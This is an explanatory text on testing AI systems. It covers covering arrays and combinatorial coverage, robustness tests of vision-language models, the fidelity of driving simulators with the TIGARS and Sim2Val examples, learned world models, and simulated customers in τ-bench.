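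## Covering combinations of conditions

Screening experiments rank factors by their average effect, so a rare combination that often fails may barely affect the ranking. Testers who use *combinatorial interaction testing* cover combinations instead of estimating effects. They choose a small number t and make sure that every combination of values of any t factors occurs in at least one test. With t = 2, the pedestrian detector's tests have to include a rainy night, however rare rainy nights are.

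### Covering arrays

A list of tests that meets this requirement is a *covering array* of strength t. The following array has strength 2 and covers four factors with two values each:

| Test | Light | Weather | Windscreen | Clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clean | Plain |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Dirty | Reflective |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dirty | Reflective |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Clean | Reflective |
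| 5 | Night | Rain | Dirty | Plain |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. The four factors form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 in total. Each test covers six of these, and the five tests together cover all 24. Testing every combination of all four factors would take sixteen tests.

The *t-way coverage* of a set of tests is the fraction of the possible t-way combinations that it contains. For n factors with v values each, there are v<sup>t</sup> × C(n, t) possible combinations, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n. The five tests above have a two-way coverage of 100%, but they contain only 20 of the 32 three-way combinations, so their three-way coverage is 62.5%. For example, no test is on a dry night with a clean windscreen.

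The number of tests saved grows with the number of factors. A NIST tutorial (2019) describes a system with ten on/off settings. Testing every combination would take 1,024 tests. The settings form 120 triples, each with eight combinations of values, which makes 960 combinations to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, one from each triple, and an array printed in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* covers all 960 in 13 tests.

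According to NIST, the size of a covering array is roughly proportional to v<sup>t</sup> log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values per factor, and t is the number of factors in each combination covered. Going from 10 factors to 100 therefore only doubles the number of tests, while doubling the number of values per factor makes a three-way array eight times as large. NIST has built arrays for more than 2,000 factors but advises testers to keep the values per factor below about ten. Testers therefore have to divide a quantity such as distance into a few ranges, and they can miss a failure that occurs in only part of a range.

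Some combinations can't occur, such as snow in hot weather, and testers have to exclude them without losing the others. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One rule forbids a particular operating system, browser and network together, which leaves 34 of the 36 combinations. Nine tests cover every permitted pair of settings, and fewer couldn't, because the operating systems and browsers alone form nine pairs.

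Many of the fractional factorial designs used for screening are *orthogonal arrays*, in which each combination of values occurs equally often. That balance helps testers estimate effects separately, but it requires extra tests and is impossible for some sets of factors. A covering array only has to include each combination at least once. For four on/off factors, an orthogonal array of strength 2 needs eight tests, while a covering array of the same strength needs five.

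A covering array determines which conditions to test but not how many trials to run in each. Running each test once makes sense for software that always gives the same output for the same input, but the detector misses only 20% of pedestrians on rainy nights. If the testers ran each of the five tests with one pedestrian, they would have two encounters on rainy nights and a 64% chance of seeing no misses (assuming dirt and clothing make no difference). They would need seven pedestrians in each test to reduce that chance below 5%.

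### How many factors a failure needs

If every failure depends on at most t factors, a covering array of strength t includes the conditions for every failure, provided the testers chose the right factors and values. Between 1999 and 2004, NIST researchers examined failure reports to find out how large t has to be. *Pairwise testing*, with t = 2, was already popular, but according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, nobody had investigated how often failures depend on more than two factors.

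Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, analysed recalls from 1983 to 1997 of devices such as insulin pumps and cardiac monitors. They could identify the type of fault in 342 recalls, and 109 of those recall reports had enough detail to show which conditions triggered the failure. All but three of these 109 failures needed only one or two conditions. For example, one ventilator could fail when its altitude was set to 0 metres and it was delivering less than 2.2 litres per minute. The most complex failure needed four conditions: a pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

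Wallace and Kuhn calculate that for a device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each, 180 tests would cover every pair of settings for any two inputs, although there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations. Their evidence has a gap, because 233 of the failure reports they studied were vague, often giving the cause only as "software error". Failures that need many conditions are harder to diagnose, so they may be more common among these reports than among the detailed ones.

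The researchers also studied a web browser, a web server and a distributed database at NASA. According to Qin and colleagues' summary, tests covering all pairs of factors would have detected over 70% of the faults, and tests covering all triples about 90%. A few failures needed as many as six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* states that no failure needing more than six has been found, in these studies or since. NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule* and describes tests of all five-way or six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they don't guarantee finding every defect.

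The rule may hold because all four kinds of software consist largely of instructions that people wrote. A programmer who writes "if the altitude is 0 and the flow is below 2.2" creates a branch that depends on two factors, and few programmers write conditions that depend on seven. NIST also uses branches to check the list of factors. If tests from a covering array never reach some branches, the testers have probably left out a factor or divided another factor's values badly.

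A neural network does much the same arithmetic on every picture, with no separate branch of code for rain or darkness. One picture is usually enough to run all of its code, so NIST's check can't reveal a missing factor. The network's response to rain at night depends on millions of learned numbers, and there is no obvious reason why its failures should depend on at most six of the factors a tester would name. The rule therefore needs separate evidence for neural networks.

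### Comparing deployment data with training data

Testers can also calculate the coverage of tests they already have. In a study of conventional software, Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects and found that t-way coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a set would detect.

For machine learning, the list of all possible combinations is less helpful, because many of them never occur in real data. Researchers therefore compare two sets of data with each other. Let D be the data from deployment and T the data used for training or testing. The *set-difference coverage* is the share of the t-way combinations in D that are absent from T:

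SDCC<sub>t</sub>(D, T) = |D<sub>t</sub> − T<sub>t</sub>| / |D<sub>t</sub>|

D<sub>t</sub> and T<sub>t</sub> are the sets of t-way combinations that occur in D and T, respectively. If the detector's training data include no rainy nights, one of the four combinations of light and weather in deployment is missing, so the value is 25%. A high value is bad, despite the name. The order of D and T also matters, because swapping them gives zero in this example.

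In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested whether this measure predicts errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then showed it digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether that digit normally has a closed loop, how dark the image was, and which of 25 regions it fell into according to a second network trained to compress images.

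Accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% on digits rotated by 90 degrees. Over the same range, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 0 to 28%. But someone about to deploy the network would want the opposite comparison, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training. That share stayed between 5% and 10% at every rotation, with no clear trend as accuracy fell.

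The measure was more useful for individual images. At 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair. The gap appeared at every angle. Even so, checking for new pairs would be a poor way to decide which images are safe. Images without new pairs were so much more common that they accounted for about three quarters of the errors at 45 degrees and over 90% at 15 degrees.

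Cody and colleagues report that they found no correlation between coverage and error without the fourth factor, because rotation barely affects darkness or loops. They knew that rotation was the problem, so they could add a factor that responded to it. Testers who don't know what will change in deployment may choose factors that don't respond to the change, and then even perfect coverage would be falsely reassuring.

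They say their results rebut Li and colleagues, who found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural images. But both findings could be correct, because Li and colleagues measured coverage of the activity inside a network, while the new experiment measured coverage of a few descriptions of the image.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, extended the work to six small datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three simple kinds of classifier and split the test cases into those each classifier got right and those it got wrong. They calculated what share of the training combinations was missing from each group. This share differed between the two groups in nearly every comparison, which they take as evidence that the measure can anticipate errors.

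Some of this difference probably comes from the groups' sizes. A classifier that is 90% accurate gets nine times as many cases right as wrong, so the group of wrong cases will contain fewer of the training combinations even if the errors are random. Cody and Freeman also found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, as one would expect if size were part of the explanation.

The results depended strongly on the dataset, so the researchers tried replacing the original factors with learned ones that keep different classes further apart. In 18 comparisons, the best of three learning methods did better than the original factors in ten, equally well in five and worse in three, all three on rice data. The learning methods used the correct answers for all the data, including the test cases. Developers wouldn't have those answers for new data from deployment, so the improvement may be smaller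 in practice.

### Changing the picture and the question together

A more direct way to learn how a neural network responds to combinations is to test all of them, then check what a smaller set of tests would have missed. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about pictures, using 1,500 questions and four open models. These models had 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading commercial models.

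They changed each picture in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typing errors, letters replaced by neighbouring keys, characters confused as in a bad scan, spacing or punctuation, and capital letters). Each change had four strengths, which gave 20 versions of each picture and 20 of each question, or 400 combinations. Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and judged that all of them kept their meaning.

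Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and with each of the 40 single changes. It failed on 28.7% of these with at least one of the 400 combinations of changes. The newer Qwen3-VL failed on 25.8% of 658 such questions. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question had a few confused characters, but answered "Brown" with both changes together.

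When Wan and Wang reran the failed combinations, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passing combinations failed on the rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a grading mistake would matter most, and judged about 80% of them valid.

Testers often try only the most severe conditions. Here that would mean 25 tests per question, one for each pairing of a picture change with a text change, both at full strength. Of the questions that passed all 25 tests, 14.1% still failed under another combination for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL. One reason is that a stronger change doesn't necessarily include the weaker one. The version of a question with more typing errors may have them in different words, and may leave intact an important word that the weaker version damages.

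Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 tests for each question. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each way would have found:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which three other models often failed | 80% | 80% |

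Covering arrays did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 did worse than starting with the strongest changes. Results from other models were the best guide. Collecting them takes more than 300,000 queries, so using them makes sense mainly for developers who have already tested earlier models in the same way.

The result depends on how the testers define the factors, so it does not by itself show that the interaction rule fails for neural networks. These arrays treated the kind and strength of the picture change and the kind and strength of the text change as four separate factors. Covering every pair of their values takes only 25 tests, but a pairwise array may leave out "slight blur with moderately confused characters" because that combination specifies all four factors. An array that covers all triples would need at least 100 tests and could also leave it out.

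Testers could instead use two factors, the version of the picture and the version of the question, with 20 values each. Covering all pairs then means running all 400 combinations, which would find every failure in the study. The same failure can be a four-way or a two-way interaction, depending on how testers define the factors. A report of "100% pairwise coverage" therefore means little unless it lists the factors and their values.

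Wan and Wang's study also can't show how many changes it takes to cause a failure, because they never applied two changes to the same picture or two to the same question. Sawada and Kasahara's robot-arm experiment can't show this either, because it included no tests with two or three disturbances. To find out whether something like the interaction rule holds for neural networks, researchers would have to test combinations of every size on the same inputs and record the size of the smallest one that causes each failure.

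### Coverage and frequency

Qwen2.5-VL answered only about 0.5% of the altered versions of those 540 questions incorrectly, but 28.7% of the questions failed at least once. If every altered version had been equally likely to fail, about 87% of the questions would have failed at least once, so the failures were concentrated in certain questions. The 28.7% figure is more useful for judging whether a question is vulnerable, while 0.5% is closer to how often users would get a wrong answer. It would match that rate only if users' pictures and questions had these 400 combinations of changes equally often.

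Wiesbrock's objection to combinatorial testing of AI systems is that testers choose the combinations without regard to how often they occur, so the pass rate doesn't describe the system's accuracy in use. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) examined this problem using a program that detects objects in photographs. They selected photographs to cover all pairs, triples or groups of four from a simple list of features, and compared the results with those from random samples. The more combinations a selection had to cover, the less it resembled the program's training data. They concluded that such tests can't reproduce the developer's accuracy figures.

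In another experiment, Wiesbrock and Großmann used a network that recognises features of pedestrians, such as age or clothing, with a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that included all combinations of features equally often gave clearly different figures. The result was much closer to the reported accuracy when each feature had its proper frequency, and closer still when the features also occurred together about as often as they should. Rough estimates of the frequencies worked about as well as exact ones. But they drew these test sets from the network's training data, so they showed that frequencies help to reproduce the developer's figure, but didn't test whether that figure would be right on a real street.

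Testers can seldom weight the results from a covering array afterwards, as in Wiesbrock's example of the cats and dogs. The array for ten on/off factors includes only 13 of the 1,024 full combinations, so testers would have to guess the failure rates in the other 99% from those 13 tests, using assumptions about how the factors interact.

Combinatorial tests are designed to find failures, not to estimate how common failures are. Random sampling is a slow way to find the detector's weakness on rainy nights, because testers need about 467 randomly chosen encounters to get 14 on rainy nights. The array of five tests, with seven pedestrians in each, provides 14 in 35 encounters. Those 35 encounters give no useful estimate of the overall miss rate, but they would probably include a miss on a rainy night.

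This defence works best for conventional software, where a programmer can correct the fault behind a failed test, so it doesn't matter much how often the fault would have occurred. Wiesbrock and Großmann argue that a neural network's failed test isn't a bug in this sense, because some errors are always to be expected and developers can't correct one without retraining the network. If a pedestrian detector misses someone on one rainy night, that could be bad luck or a sign that it misses a fifth of pedestrians in such conditions.

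Testers can estimate the failure rate in a particular condition by running more trials in it. If the rate is high, they can look up how often the condition occurs, exclude it from the operational design domain, or collect more training data for it. They still need a representative sample to estimate the overall failure rate.

In *M3-Test*, testing the strongest changes first found more failures than covering arrays did with the same number of tests, which weakens the case for covering arrays as the best way to find them. But that method requires testers to know which values are the most severe. This is obvious for blur, but Kidd and Spivey's trials showed that it may not be for pedestrians' clothing. A covering array includes both kinds of clothing, so testers don't have to guess which is harder.

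## Simulating the physical environment

Even the five tests with seven pedestrians each would take a long time on a real track, especially if the testers had to wait for rain. In a simulator, they can create rain on demand, and nobody gets hurt when the system fails. But they then have to show that the simulator behaves enough like the real world.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. It divides a test setup into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the vehicle's position, the steering and braking, and the computer that runs the driving software. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, for example, a real control computer receives simulated sensor data. In *vehicle-in-the-loop*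 testing, a real car might brake on an empty track for a virtual pedestrian.

A drone simulator also has to include gusts of wind, because a drone tested only in steady wind never has to recover from one. It has to include GPS dropouts and communication delays as well. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) lists all three among the disturbances that directly affect a drone's control, and notes that some simulators built for perception research cannot change the environment over time.

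A simulator that is easier than the real world gives testers *false confidence*, because the system passes tests that it would fail in reality. A simulator that is harder, or wrong in a way that confuses the system, gives *false alarms*, and engineers waste time on faults that the system doesn't have.

### Fidelity depends on the purpose

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulated part of the environment behaves like the real one, for a stated purpose. A simulator can be good enough for one question and not for another, as with Zeigler's experimental frames.

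*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners in automated vehicle testing, from nine companies in six countries. They included testers, engineers and managers with 2 to 12 years of experience in automated driving. Several said that a simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers or their industry partners, and the study relies on the practitioners' accounts, not on measurements of their simulators. But there is a good technical reason to believe them on this point.

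In many vehicles, the planning software receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A simulator for testing this software only has to produce a correct list and move the objects plausibly, so a pedestrian can be a plain box. The perception software produces that list from camera images or laser measurements, and may rely on shadows, reflections or textures that a person would barely notice. The practitioners named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce.

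Even for testing a planner, a perfect list of objects can be too easy. Real perception software sometimes loses a pedestrian for half a second or puts a car a metre from its true position, and the planner has to handle these errors. Testers who replace perception with the correct answers learn only how the planner behaves when perception makes no errors. To learn how it handles them, testers have to add realistic errors to the list, which requires measuring those of the real perception software.

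One engineer told Song and colleagues that a neural network may behave differently after developers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware. A simulation that uses the original network then tests a slightly different system from the one in the vehicle, even if the simulated images are realistic.

### The lidar data that TIGARS left out

TIGARS, a research project with British and Japanese partners, used a golf cart as its test vehicle. The cart combined a neural network for detecting objects in camera images, a stereo camera for judging distance, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that the lidar simulation was too slow to run in full, so the team kept only the data from the front ±15 degrees. The team justified this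 by saying that it did not affect the test cases.

That argument holds only if anything that could change the cart's decision stays inside this 30-degree wedge throughout every test. A car straight ahead does, but an obstacle 2 metres to one side leaves the wedge when the cart is still about 7.5 metres away (2 / tan 15°). The cart's software must also reach the same decision without lidar points from outside the wedge. This may not be true, because the lidar was also part of a safety monitor that checked the camera's blind spot for obstacles and overrode the normal controls if one came too close. If part of the blind spot lay outside the wedge, the simulated monitor couldn't detect obstacles there.

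The team reduced the data so that the simulation would take about as long as the real system. But if the real software takes longer to process a full scan than a small part of one, the simulated cart may react too quickly.

The argument would fail for a pedestrian crossing from the side. Suppose the cart is moving at 10 km/h and a pedestrian, walking at 1.4 metres per second at right angles to its path, is on course to collide with it. As long as both keep their speed, the pedestrian stays about 27 degrees from straight ahead of the cart until they collide, so the simulated lidar would never detect the pedestrian. It would also miss the pedestrian at any other cart speed below about 19 km/h. The camera might still detect the pedestrian, but the test couldn't show whether the lidar would have helped.

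The team may well have been right about the tests it ran, which concentrated on the control algorithm. It could have checked by computing the full scan for a few recorded scenes, even if that was slow, and comparing the resulting brake commands. But the argument covers only those test cases, so anyone who later adds a crossing pedestrian has to make it again. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) instead base a reduction on how the system works. They split driving scenarios into simpler ones because an autopilot applies traffic rules according to local knowledge and context. If that is true of a particular autopilot, it justifies leaving out distant traffic in a whole class of tests. For an autopilot that is a neural network taking in the entire scene, testers would need evidence that it ignores distant traffic.

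TIGARS also tested the cart indoors on rollers, with printed panels standing in for cars and people. The object detector often classified the panel with a car on it as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. The lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or measured its distance wrongly. Neither problem had appeared in the simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the problems found only indoors to bought-in equipment not behaving as it was supposed to. So the lidar failure shows that the simulator couldn't test the safety monitor properly, but it doesn't prove that the missing data mattered.

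The bed is partly a false alarm, since real cars don't have white borders. A physical test can be unrealistic too. The room was so small that the team had to scale down the cart's distances and speeds, which affected the timing of its responses.

The simulator had timing problems of its own. It processed only about 57 seconds of data in each minute, so the delay built up during a test. Its timing also varied between runs, so tests weren't repeatable. If a test gives a different result after a software change, testers can't assume the change caused it.

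### Comparing simulated and real runs

The most direct way to validate a simulator is to run the same system through matching scenarios in simulation and in reality. For a sensor alone, testers can compare the measurements. NVIDIA, for example, drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar around a test site in California to collect real data for validating its simulated lidar. For a whole vehicle, testers also have to compare how it behaves and whether it passes each test.

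A simulator can produce realistic images and still predict the wrong outcome. In the earlier example, the car starts to brake half a second after detecting a pedestrian 25 metres ahead and stops in time. If the real car takes 0.8 seconds, it needs just over 25 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. A simulator that used the shorter delay would wrongly show the car stopping in time, even if every image were perfect. In other cases, the images could look quite wrong without changing the result. Sensitivity analysis, such as Ngo and colleagues' work on radar, can help to find which differences between simulation and reality affect the outcome.

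Lambertenghi and colleagues found that researchers measure images and sensor data far more often than outcomes. Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the vehicle passed or a driver had to take over. Just three covered sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so companies may have done more comparisons than it shows.

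The reviewers want researchers to publish a full table of paired results. Here is an invented one for 200 scenarios:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes in simulation | 170 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 14 | 12 |

The simulator agrees with reality in 182 of the 200 scenarios, or 91%, but a useless simulator in which the vehicle always passes would agree in 92%. The error counts are more informative than the overall agreement. The simulator missed four of the 16 real failures, and 14 of the 26 failures it reported were false alarms.

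Some disagreement in such a table may be due to chance. A car that turns slightly earlier in reality than in simulation will meet a different situation a few seconds later, and repeated runs can differ even within one simulator. Testers therefore need to run each scenario several times in simulation and in reality, and use the same definition of failure for both. To claim that the simulator predicts how a vehicle will drive, they also need real driving, not just recordings.

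A match between simulated and real results supports the simulator only in conditions like those compared. Suppose testers of the hypothetical pedestrian detector validate a simulator on dry nights and rainy days, and the simulated miss rates match the real ones of 3% on dry nights and 2% on rainy days. The simulator might render darkness and raindrops correctly but leave out the glare of headlights on a wet road. It could then give a miss rate of about 4% on rainy nights, when the true rate is 20%. Running more simulated trials would make the testers more confident in the 4% estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate.

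Testers can still use an inaccurate simulator to estimate a real failure rate more precisely. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe *Sim2Val*, a method that combines paired runs with a statistical technique called *control variates*. The testers run a random sample of scenarios both ways, then run many more in simulation only. If r and s are the real and simulated failure rates in the paired scenarios, and S is the simulated rate in the large set, the estimate is

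R̂ = r + c(S − s)

In the table, r is 8% and s is 13%. The best value of c is the real failure rate in scenarios that fail in simulation (12/26) minus the real failure rate in those that pass (4/174), which is about 0.44. If the simulated failure rate in the large set is 15%, the paired sample was probably a bit too easy, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 0.44 × (15% − 13%) = 8.9%.

The simulator overstates the failure rate, but this has little effect on the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated rates. With unlimited simulation, the method reduces the number of real tests needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. For the simulator in the table, ρ is about 0.54, so the reduction is only about 30%, despite the 91% agreement. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction would be 81%. The paired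 scenarios must come from the same mix as the large set, and that mix must resemble real use.

### What the rules require

Before simulated tests can count towards approval of a vehicle or train, developers have to show that the simulator is a good enough substitute. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) think this is right in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*. They propose running some tests on the original equipment in its real environment and the rest in simulation.

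The EU's rules for approving vehicles before sale include principles for judging whether a simulation is credible. According to *Can virtual testing meet robust validation requirements?* (Grant, 2024), developers must demonstrate that their simulation is capable, accurate, correct and suitable, and must set out what training and experience its users need. Accuracy refers to agreement with real data, while correctness refers to the simulation's own data and algorithms. A simulator can therefore be correct but inaccurate if it properly solves the wrong equations.

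These principles don't specify how close the agreement has to be. Gil Amid of Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, told Grant that no regulation gave guidance on correlation, because regulators knew they would have to trust virtual testing but didn't know how. The UN's guidelines on assessing automated driving, known as NATM, also cover the evaluation of simulation tools. In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues still left for future work the task of turning such objectives into measurable criteria for particular claims, including which differences are acceptable. A simulator that misses a quarter of real failures might be good enough for deciding what to test on a track but not as evidence of safety.

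Matt Daley of rFpro, which makes driving simulators, wants suppliers to state where in an operational design domain their simulation isn't valid, so that developers know where to test physically. This seems a sensible minimum, though suppliers can only list the limits they have found. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they don't need an authority's approval beforehand. But Amid said that no developer there would release a system on the basis of virtual tests alone.

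### Searching in a coarse simulator first

Detailed simulators are slow, so testers may want to look for possible failures in a simpler one, then check them in the detailed one. Engineers call this *multi-fidelity* testing. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) gave an early demonstration with a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing.

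In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls the environment, such as the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's measurements. It receives a large penalty if no collision happens and smaller penalties for unlikely actions. It therefore learns to cause collisions in the most likely way it can find. For example, it scores better if the car hits a pedestrian who walks a little faster than expected than if it hits one who leaps in front of it.

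Koren and colleagues first used this search to find a collision in a coarse simulator. They then started the detailed simulator just before the end of that collision and let the program learn to cause a collision from there. Each time it succeeded, they moved the starting point closer to the beginning. The program could depart from the original sequence, so it could find a similar failure even if that exact sequence didn't cause a collision in the detailed simulator.

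They compared the number of detailed steps with the number needed to search in the detailed simulator alone:

| What the coarse simulator simplified | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, coarse search first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time steps of 0.5 instead of 0.1 seconds | 44,800 | 19,760 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 |
| No tracking of the pedestrian between measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 |
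| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 |

The new method took between 4.7% and 44.1% as many detailed steps. When the program also kept what it had learned in the coarse simulator, the share fell as low as 6.1% in the second and third cases, though in other trials it found no failure. In the third case, the method used 112,000 coarse steps to save 26,200 detailed ones, which is worthwhile only if a coarse step takes less than about a quarter as much computation as a detailed one.

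Many failures in a coarse simulator are false alarms, and the method discards these with fairly little computation. The program gets a limited number of attempts from each starting point. If it causes no collision from five starting points in a row, the testers reject the candidate failure and try another. The first attempts are short because they begin near the end of the collision, and the testers can often reject hopeless candidates early. A rejection doesn't prove that the failure was false, since a longer search might have found a collision.

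Missed failures are harder to catch, because the testers rerun only what failed in the coarse simulator. Suppose the simulator in the invented table is the coarse one, and the real runs are the detailed check. Testers who reran all 26 simulated failures would identify all 14 false alarms, but they would miss the four scenarios that pass in simulation and fail in reality. If they also reran 26 of the 174 scenarios that passed in simulation, chosen at random, they would have only about a 48% chance of finding at least one of the four.

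Some failures can't occur in the coarse simulator. In the third case above, it left out the software that tracks the pedestrian, so no coarse run could show whether that software reacted too slowly when a pedestrian suddenly sped up. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may exist and that starting from coarse failures could make them harder to find. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find a likely failure to learn from, but a potentially critical flaw when the aim is to estimate the total failure probability. Testers can reduce the problem by reserving some detailed runs for scenarios that pass in the coarse simulator, especially those that depend on what it omits.

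### Learned simulators

Engineers increasingly build simulators from recorded data, because they can't write equations for every reflection and texture. *LiDARsim* (2020) begins with a physical model of the laser, then uses a neural network to make the output look more like real lidar data. One question behind it was whether a vehicle would detect a goose on the road, but the learned correction may be unreliable for geese if the recordings contain hardly any.

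Newer simulators rebuild whole scenes from camera recordings or use a *world model*. Here, a world model is a neural network that predicts what the sensors would record next after a given action, not the mathematical description that Dalrymple and colleagues want for safety proofs. The people Song and colleagues interviewed expected world models to become more important in testing, but the researchers warn that the models' usefulness still depends on their fidelity, controllability and reliability.

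The three scene-rebuilding simulators in Gao and colleagues' turn tests ranked the driving models differently, so they can't all have predicted the models' real-world order. Even agreement between simulators wouldn't show that their ranking was correct, because simulators trained on similar recordings may make the same mistakes.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers adapted Veo, a video-generation model, into a world model that predicts what a two-armed robot's cameras would show as it moves. They used it to test eight versions of the robot's control network on five tasks, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They reported that the simulator accurately predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds.

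This is good evidence that a world model can help developers choose between versions of a robot's software, although it comes from the company that made both the simulator and the robot's software. It is weaker evidence about failure rates. A simulator that showed every version failing half as often as it really does would still rank the versions correctly, but a developer who relied on its figures would think the robot much more reliable than it is. Results on a robot that handles objects are also weak evidence about cars, where the failures that matter most are rare collisions, and a model trained on ordinary driving has had few examples of them to learn from.

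## Simulating users, tools and deployment for language models

A test environment for a customer-service agent mostly needs a customer for the agent to talk to and software for it to act on, rather than the simulated cameras and physics a robot needs. Testers usually have a second language model play the customer. They replace the company's live systems with a made-up database, or have another model invent the replies that the agent's tools would return. They can also cut a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply.

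### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, a language model follows written instructions to play a customer who wants, for example, to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent under test can look up and change the records of a fictional airline or shop, and it has to follow the company's policies. It passes if the database ends up with the right contents.

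In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such customers resemble people. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, paid 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Its success rate was 63.6% with people, but higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, and as high as 77.8% with one of them.

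In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if available, the order number. A human participant typed only the name and ZIP code and later couldn't say which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a reservation the agent had just said was for a different trip. A test with simulated customers like these hardly checks whether an agent can cope with people who answer in fragments or won't go along with its mistakes.

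Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the *User-Sim Index*:

USI = [D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub> + D<sub>3</sub> + D<sub>4</sub> + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The first four terms compare simulators with people on writing style, how much information they give and when, how they express doubt or ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each term is the average score on several measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, so GPT-4o scores 6.7 on that measurement.

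ECE, the *expected calibration error*, measures the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated the gap at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent agree with people's ratings in a survey.

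DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0. The researchers recruited three separate groups of people for the same tasks, and comparing these groups with each other gave an index of 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. The four models trained specially to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

A single index can obscure the result a tester needs. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. A tester estimating a success rate might therefore do better with GPT-4o than with a simulator with a higher index. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

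GPT-5.1 was particularly poor at matching people's ratings. It rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% for the overall score. τ-bench's automatic check of the database could not replace people's opinions either. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

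Some of the gap between the 63.6% and 77.8% success rates may be due to participants' mistakes rather than to the simulators being too cooperative. A participant who misreads the instructions can leave the database in the wrong state however well the agent performs. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the agent did worse with the four specialised simulators than with people. They used an automated check to remove participants who played their part badly, but in a trial on 51 conversations it let through 2 of the 11 that a researcher had rejected.

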